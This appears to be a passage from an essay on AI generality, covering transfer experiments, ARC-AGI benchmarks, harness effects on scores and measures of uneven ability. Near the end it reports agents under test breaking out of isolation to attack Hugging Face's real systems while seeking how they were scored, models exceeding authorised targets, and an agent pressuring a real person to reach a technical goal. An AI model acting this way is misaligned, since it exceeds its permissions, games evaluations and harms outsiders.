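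They then built a simplified mathematical model of this process, in which training on mathematics removes the strategies that mathematics doesn't favour and leaves the rest in their old proportions. Suppose that before this training, an AI model facing a new problem tries exhaustive search 50% of the time, algebra 30% and working backwards 20%. If training removes exhaustive search, the AI model will then use algebra 60% of the time and work backwards 40%. If only algebra solves the problem, and the AI model always carries it out correctly, the success rate doubles from 30% to 60%. If only exhaustive search solves it, the success rate falls from 50% to zero. Real training is less drastic, but the example shows how a single change can help in one field and harm in another.

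This explanation supports a limited version of the shared-core claim. Fields have some strategies in common, so improving a strategy in one field can improve results in another. But different pairs of fields share different strategies, so there is no single ability for training to improve.

### Mathematics and programming

Studies conflict on whether training in mathematics improves programming and vice versa, although both require exact reasoning in many steps, which should make transfer between them likely. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that training in either improved the other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), researchers trained small models to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Training on mathematical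 solutions made a model better at picking programs, but training on programs did little for mathematics. The researchers suspected that the reward was less reliable for programs, because a faulty program can pass a short list of tests.

Researchers disagree about why transfer occurs when it does. One group found that mathematics training helped mainly with programming problems that contain some mathematics, such as counting or algebra, which would suggest that the gains come from overlap in subject matter. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* instead attributes the gains to more careful work, such as checking unusual cases and staying consistent with earlier steps, which could help in many fields.

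*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) provides a clearer example of a general skill. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems over several rounds with comments from a teacher. On programming problems, the model's first attempts were no better than before the training, but it used feedback better and solved more problems by the end of the conversation. Its skill at learning from comments had carried over from mathematics to programming.

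The transfer experiments partly support the shared-core claim. Some pairs of fields are a little like the blue and red cars in Yudkowsky's example, though even mathematics and programming are further apart than that. Other pairs that seem similar to people, such as mathematics and zebra puzzles, are far apart for these models. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the largest models may transfer more. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues found much the same pattern at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion, so their results give no sign that the gaps close quickly as models grow.

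### What the models learn in pretraining

All of these experiments start after pretraining, when a model has already trained on text from almost every field. They can't measure how much learning one field improved performance in others during pretraining, where most of the breadth comes from. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines that earlier stage, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' training data.

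The researchers gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions about short sums, the slopes of lines or simple equations. They then used a mathematical approximation to estimate how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. An exact measurement would have meant retraining the model without each document in turn, and 5 million training runs were impractical. In a separate check on a smaller training set, they removed the documents that the method had picked out, and the retrained model's accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

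For factual questions, the models relied on different documents each time. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. Answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. But a document that helped with one question about slopes tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, for example by giving the formula for a slope or code that calculates it.

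This is good evidence that the models learned methods for these problems as well as memorising facts. It also helps explain how one network can answer more questions than its training text contains. But Ruis and colleagues found these shared methods only among questions of the same type. A method for calculating any slope is much narrower than an ability used in mathematics as well as law or medicine.

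Computer code was a possible exception. For every type of reasoning question that Ruis and colleagues studied, code was much more common among the most influential documents than in the training data as a whole, though some of its influence was harmful. Models may learn methods from code that apply to several kinds of problem, which the researchers raised as an open question.

A direct test would be to pretrain two large models, leaving one whole field out of the text for one of them, and compare how quickly each learns that field. If fields rely mostly on the same abilities, the model trained without the field should catch up after a little training on it. DeepMind ran a small version of this test with four tasks it held back from Gato, and the results were mixed. Running the test with a modern language model would be expensive, and removing all trace of a field such as medicine from web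 text would be hard.

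## Can the models go beyond the tasks they were trained on?

The new-domain claim is that a system can both learn domains nobody prepared it for and plan across several domains at once. Learning new domains is hard to test in a pretrained model because its training text covers almost every subject people write about. A model that can discuss both tax law and beekeeping was probably trained on a lot of text about each. The transfer experiments don't settle the question, for the same reason.

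### Shallow patterns or understanding

Some critics accept that the models are broad but attribute this breadth to a vast store of shallow patterns. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 this way in his 2021 conversation with Ngo. He and his colleague Nate Soares took a similar view of ChatGPT in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online material for their book on superintelligence. They accepted that ChatGPT was more general than earlier AI systems, but thought it a reasonable guess that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was less general at reasoning than a human child. They wrote that GPT-5 can recite from far more textbooks, but that a child plausibly does comparable tasks with "deeper mental gears".

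A model that has memorised enough patterns could pass most examinations and still fail when a task differs from anything in its training. Similarly, a taxi driver who has memorised a thousand routes may do as well as one who understands the street map, until a closed bridge requires a new route.

Ngo replied that memorising and understanding lie on a spectrum. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to represent them abstractly and work out some parts of a pattern from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of the world. The finding by Ruis and colleagues that models learn a general method for calculating slopes fits this account. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position until he saw what the GPT models could do.

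Yudkowsky answered that someone could accept all this and still doubt that networks like GPT-3 would reach human depth. Earlier designs had memorised shallow patterns but struggled with deeper ones, and the transformer might have its own limit. On this version of the objection, the two men disagreed about how far along the spectrum a given design can go.

Ngo also pointed out that several grand challenges of AI were solved by systems far less general than people had expected. The program that mastered chess was useless for almost anything else. Go, StarCraft and protein folding needed more flexible learning, but the systems that succeeded at them were still nowhere near general. He expected the same of proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. A narrow system may therefore find a way to pass a test designed to measure general intelligence.

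### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to design a test that would avoid this problem. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a machine if its developers supplied the chess knowledge or let it practise on millions of games. Chollet argued that developers with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can give a system as much skill as they like. That skill is then weak evidence of how the system would handle anything else.

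Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition allows for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had) and the generalisation difficulty of each task (how far the test differs from the practice). He expressed generalisation difficulty, $GD$, using Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of program length that Legg and Hutter had used:

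$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid P)}{H(S)}$$

Here $P$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible in the practice situations, and $S$ is the shortest program that does well enough in the test. $H(S)$ is the complexity of $S$ in bits, and $H(S \mid P)$ is the number of bits needed to produce $S$ given $P$.

Suppose $S$ has a complexity of 1,000 bits and producing it from $P$ takes another 300 bits. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.3. If $P$ already passes the test, the difficulty is close to zero, and a high score is no evidence of intelligence. Chollet's full formula roughly weights each task a system masters by its generalisation difficulty, then divides by the system's priors and experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice rates higher.

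Chollet also distinguished between situations that are new to the system and situations that are new to both the system and its developer. He called success in the second kind "developer-aware generalization". The distinction matters because a developer who knows what a test looks like can prepare the system for it, even without seeing the questions. The new-domain claim requires developer-aware generalization because it concerns domains that nobody prepared the system for.

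Some critics think Chollet's definition is too narrow. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that acquiring skills efficiently is all people mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a test built on the definition may only measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet didn't claim that his was the only correct definition. His definition does fit the new-domain claim well, because Yudkowsky also thought of general intelligence as an ability to learn.

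### Puzzles with a different rule each time

Along with his definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in any enclosed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old ones doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

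The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of operations its designers had written by hand. Making language models bigger helped little. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which runs the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that even the newest pretrained models did poorly on these puzzles if they had to answer without reasoning at length first.

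Two techniques improved the scores. One is test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using a puzzle's examples before the network answers. It raised the best score in the 2024 contest to 53.5%. The other is the long reasoning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 and o3 models. An early version of o3 scored 76% in December 2024. These results support the shallow-pattern objection for GPT-3, because models that simply continued text could not solve even elementary puzzles of an unfamiliar kind, but weaken it for the later models, which kept the same basic kind of network and had learned to work through a problem.

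ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first set, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average test-taker solved 60% of them. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

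ARC Prize suspects that some of this skill comes from what Chollet calls "buying" skill with training data, whether or not AI companies meant to do so. A developer can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, the model will have been trained on something close to almost any puzzle in the test, even if the test was never included in its training data.

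As evidence, ARC Prize cited the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or specifying which colour each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC puzzles do. This is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that material.

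### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 small video games that the foundation's own studio designed. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who wins the first level by luck will soon get stuck.

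The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked whether the games were different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs would be. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, which they deliberately made harder and different in kind.

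Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. So when the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least some people can solve any given game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the score is:

$$\text{score} = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

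Here $a$ is the number of actions the model took, and $h$ is roughly the median number for the people who completed the level. If people typically need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns almost no credit. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, and later levels count for more.

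The table shows how quickly scores on one of the private sets rose in ARC Prize's standard set-up. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the Astra figure from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at the release in March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
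| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The score for Opus 4.6 comes from a revised scoring rule. The original rule compared models with the second-best of the ten human players, and the best model at the time scored 0.37% under it, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

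GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games in a different set-up. In both set-ups, a program called a harness passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model can retain.

OpenAI's engineers had noticed the problem in July, when they investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

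The engineers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

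ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. Astra's 99.9% comes from this harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra still scored 96.7% there with its extra reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the 7.8% came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

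Chollet considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer and had not been developed for the test. He objected to harnesses made to solve the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had already seen one such harness, which researchers at Duke University built using a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. With a harness like that, it is hard to tell how much of the insight came from the model and how much from the researchers.

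A setting that lets a model remember its own thoughts gives it no insight into the game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in one sitting. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, but it also reflects how well Astra chose which notes to keep. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported criticism that the adapter was proprietary and that rival developers could not use it. That is a reason to be cautious when ranking companies, but not a reason to doubt Astra's own learning.

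Astra also learned from little experience. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to finish the games would have to explore much more than people do. But once Astra had understood a game, it usually carried out the solution efficiently. It kept track of the rules in a compact notation that it made up. In one note, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

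People still learn the games much more cheaply. Astra's best run cost nearly 19,000 dollars, or about 340 dollars for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about 13 dollars per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Had anyone prepared the models?

The private games were new to Astra, but by September 2026 every leading developer knew what ARC-AGI-3 games were like. A company could have made thousands of similar games and trained its model on them. In Chollet's terms, the model would then start with much greater priors, so its quick learning within each game would be less impressive.

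The evidence on this is better for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 correctly stated the hidden rules before making its first move, which is more like recognising a familiar type of game than learning a new one. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought the results were consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

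Even with such preparation, a model still has to work out the particular rules of each game, and a year earlier no general model could have done this nearly as well as Astra. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have seen, but weaker evidence that a model can learn a domain nobody prepared it for. ARC Prize also noted that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to around this model. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

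### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematics is a different test of novelty, because a model can't memorise a proof that nobody has written. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network of points joined by lines has no line whose removal would disconnect part of it, there is a set of closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

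OpenAI claimed in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. These are the company's own claims, but mathematicians can check a published proof without relying on the company's word.

Such results can't be recitation. They are less of a problem for Yudkowsky's version of the shallow-pattern objection, because he had already allowed that a shallow system might prove a very hard theorem. In 2021 he told Ngo that he could imagine an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before anyone had built the kind of AI he most feared. He thought that designing tiny machines for factories made of proteins to build was a different order of problem.

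Proving a new theorem is also a new task in a familiar domain. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models can automate work only in domains they know well and where a computer can check their answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. If ARC Prize is right, the models' reasoning depends on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not, because people can reason about a subject they have only just encountered. Six months later, Astra learned the foundation's private games. The models had little knowledge relevant to these games unless developers had trained them on similar ones, so Astra's result counts against the argument to the extent that it did not depend on such training.

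### Learning that lasts

Astra does not retain a game from one day to the next, as a person would, unless a person or a program saves its notes. Whatever a model learns while it works is held in the text it is processing, and its weights stay the same. This was true of GPT-3 and is still true of most models in use, although they can now handle far longer texts.

Yudkowsky and Soares said limited memory of past events was one of the ways chatbots fell short of people. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they considered what it would take for AI to understand most of what people understand and learn from experience about as efficiently. They thought a little more scale might be enough, or it might take one brilliant new algorithm or four more breakthroughs, but they said nobody knew.

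One possible solution is to let a model keep adjusting its weights as it works, as test-time training does for a single puzzle. But a model that has to keep hundreds of skills risks damaging old ones when it learns new ones, which Yang and colleagues observed when they trained a model on science and then on mathematics. Companies also give the same weights to all their customers, so what a model learns from one customer, including mistakes and private information, could affect everyone else.

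Developers mostly have their models keep written notes instead. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis tried this with nine models that controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. As Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model had five practice runs at every task and could save instructions for itself. It then had to do the task in scenes with a different room layout or lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 71 points out of 100, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 46.

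All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. People also find it easier to write down a route than how to pick up a wet shirt, so notes may be a poor way to store this kind of skill.

The software that controls the robot may also have been at fault. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control tools raised GPT-6 Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five of ten attempts to all ten, with no change to the model. The humanoid scores also don't separate what the models learned during practice from what they already knew.

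Companies add lasting knowledge by training new models every few months. People still decide which domains to add, gather the data and build the tests, so much of the learning takes place in the company. A general intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense would do this work itself. AI models have started to take over some of it. According to Alberto, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had on its own carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. If models could also choose what to learn and collect the data, a family of models might learn new domains even though no single model changed after its release.

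### Planning across several domains

AlphaGo could not have planned the night-time telephone call in Yudkowsky's example, because it had no information about anything outside Go. Pretrained models have an advantage because the same network has learned about games, sleep and telephones. Researchers still need to test whether a model will combine such facts without being prompted to, and whether it can carry out a long plan to the end.

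Models can now follow a plan for a long time. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, which takes a person tens of hours, using only the images on the screen. It also completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Both games require a player to give up something now for an advantage much later, but each plan covers only a single game.

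Some AI agents have gone outside the task their developers set. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large number of agents on computer security when some of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This is similar to leaving the Go board to win the game, although the attack was largely a computing task, like the test itself.

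OpenAI later used the incident to build an evaluation that gives models a very hard or impossible task. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is evidence about Astra's restraint, not its ability to make such plans.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in August 2026 that an agent under test had put social pressure on a real person to reach a technical goal. This resembles the telephone call more than the Hugging Face attack did, because it combines knowledge of people with a technical aim. A single case shows that such planning is possible, but not how often it happens or how well it works. The agent drew on subjects that pretraining covers thoroughly, so the case supports the planning part of the new-domain claim but not the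 learning part.

Scientific research requires more planning, because a researcher has to choose a method, notice when it is failing and judge whether the result is worth anything. ASI-Bench, a benchmark published in August 2026 by researchers from Tsinghua University, MIT and other institutions, contains 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields and varies how much help the AI systems receive. According to a press release by the Swedish company Unizen AI, which was promoting its own software, 18 combinations of models and agent programs averaged about 51 points out of 100 with full instructions on the method, and about 27 with only the objective and the data. The best score fell from 72 to 52.

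In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering and produced complete studies, but the papers' original authors rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

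Two studies are a small sample, and researchers may be especially critical of someone else's answer to their own question. Both models were older than GPT-6 Astra. But the results agree with those from ASI-Bench, where the systems lost nearly half their points when they had to find the method themselves. In both cases the models were better at carrying out a research plan than at devising one.

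## How uneven are the models, and is the unevenness shrinking?

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model averaged 46 points out of 100 when it controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The evenness claim is that a general system performs at roughly one level across domains. These two scores alone are not evidence against it, because whoever writes a test decides how hard it is. If the robot test had included more walks through a warehouse and less laundry, the same model would have scored higher.

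### Measuring a model against people

To compare scores on two tests, researchers need a common reference, and they usually choose human performance. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to do this. For each test $i$, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the average human score $\mu_i$, and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely people's scores are spread:

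$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A model with a $z$ of 0 matches the average person. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model with a $z$ of 1 does better than about 84% of people. Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Google models on AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

| Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
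|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 ($z$ = 1.99) | 14.25 ($z$ = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (%) | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 ($z$ = −1.02) | 75 ($z$ = 0.47) |

They then defined a jaggedness index, $J$, as the standard deviation of a model's own $z$ scores:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tests and $\bar{z}$ is the model's average $z$. $J$ is 0 for a model that beats people by the same margin on every test or trails them by the same margin on every test. The evenness claim is therefore that $J$ is small, whatever the average. With only two tests, $J$ is half the difference between the $z$ scores. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro.

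Morris and colleagues offered this only as an illustration, and the fall in $J$ is partly due to the tests' maximum scores. The maximum on AIME is 15, which limits $z$ to 2.50, and the maximum on the puzzles limits $z$ to 1.57. A model near full marks on AIME has almost no room to improve there, so any progress on the puzzles lowers $J$.

The comparison also depends on which people the models are measured against. AIME contestants qualified through an earlier contest, while members of the public tried the puzzles. Compared with the public, both models would be much further ahead in mathematics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that every human sample is biased in some way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more readable scale, the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms at each of ten mental faculties, but this also depends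 on who is in the sample.

People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues measure a model's unevenness against the average of many people. By their definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that average counts as smooth. Yudkowsky made a similar point earlier with his example of walking and calculus.

### The jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that computers could be very good at high-level reasoning and bad at basic perception. The word "jagged" became popular after *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* described a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing up the market and writing a press release. The rest used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the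 most potential for growth. In each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it.

On the shoe project, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher. On the brand problem, 84.5% of the consultants without AI recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the training. The AI users' answers still got higher marks for coherence, which would have made their mistakes harder to notice.

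The researchers designed the two jobs to be about equally difficult for people. They pictured the limit of the AI's ability as a jagged line, with tasks that seem equally hard falling on either side of it. But they deliberately looked for a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but reaching the right answer required noticing certain details in the interviews. The experiment is good evidence that such problems existed for GPT-4 and that many professionals did not recognise them, but it cannot show how common they were.

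### Scores on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It tries to cover the whole range of mental abilities by scoring models on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from decades of factor analysis. Many of the tasks are simple for people, such as recalling a story from the day before or spotting what is wrong with a picture.

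| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the ten scores did not become more even. Their standard deviation rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1. The real spread for GPT-5 was probably wider, because the mathematics score is capped at 10 even if a model is far better than an educated adult.

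Hendrycks and colleagues warned against relying on the total score, because an AI with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that limited almost everything it did. They compared a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Legg and Hutter's formula has no such bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten abilities equally but acknowledged that other weightings could be reasonable.

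### Four skills instead of one

Epoch AI's single index of capability works fairly well for comparing models, but less well for comparing models with people. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and not much better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have had the opposite pattern. No single number can rank both groups correctly on both kinds of test.

In August 2026 a group of researchers therefore extended the index to four skills. They treated people as extra test-takers, in nine tiers that ranged from an average person to a committee of specialists. The formula for the expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ has this form:

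$$\text{score}(m,b) = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

Here $\theta_{mk}$ is test-taker $m$'s level in skill $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ draws on that skill, and $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The score from guessing is $g_b$, which is 25% on an exam with four options per question. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the original index. Because the formula adds the skills together, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but their calculations did not converge on an answer.

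They named each skill after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Skill | Typical tests | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology, chemistry, advanced mathematics | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks on a computer | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above the average person, below specialists |
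| Older question-answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Unknown, because nobody had tested recent models |

The science result depends heavily on breadth of recall. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, which is unsurprising because the questions cover far more than one person studies. The models' placing on fluid intelligence is less certain, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark and had to add assumptions, such as that a specialist is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs settled on a different solution, which put the best models below the average person on puzzles.

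### One model's strengths and weaknesses

GPT-6 Astra came out a few days later, and its profile is very uneven. It scored 98% in mathematics. When about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists tried generally easier problems from the same collection, working in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, they solved 35% between them.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 522 questions about pictures and short videos that people can answer without special knowledge. One asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, while the best of 25 models, Astra at its highest reasoning setting, got 53.6%. Astra scored 6.6% without the pictures, so it was using them.

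Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They wrote 3,466 and kept only those where every reviewer agreed on the answer, which made a high human score likely. But people also got 85.7% right on the questions they felt unsure about, so this selection can't explain the whole gap with Astra.

Astra's performance is uneven even within vision. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. They gave every model three attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Astra solved 83.4% of the questions that required telling similar things apart but only 27.5% of those that required counting, where no other model did better.

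On this evidence, the evenness claim is false for the models of 2026. Astra can do mathematics that few people can do, but it often fails to count the objects in a photograph. These two abilities would rank at different levels against any sample of people.

### Where the gaps come from

Models from different companies tend to have the same weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports that several systems had similar relative strengths and weaknesses but different overall levels of ability. They were strongest in language and factual memory, and weakest in planning and in object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Guo and colleagues found that when at least five models failed the same question, typically about 80% of them failed for the same reason. These common weaknesses therefore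 probably come from data and methods that the companies share.

The most obvious cause of the unevenness is what the training data covers. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that models do best in knowledge, writing and mathematics, where they can draw on a huge amount of text. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that text and pictures record what people did but often leave out the mental work behind it. Someone who counts the eggs in a photograph may write down "eighteen", but not how they kept track of the eggs they had already counted.

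Models can also fail on combinations that are rare in their training data. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to draw a dog with five legs, when almost every dog in its training pictures will have had four. This explanation is plausible, but it needs to be tested with an experiment. Su and colleagues said that only further training could show whether more data would close a particular gap.

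Developers can also improve some skills more than others through reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the result, as it can in mathematics and programming but not in judging whether advice was wise. Morris and colleagues suggested that this kind of training may increase jaggedness. The transfer experiments give this some support, since training on mathematics did little to improve performance on zebra puzzles.

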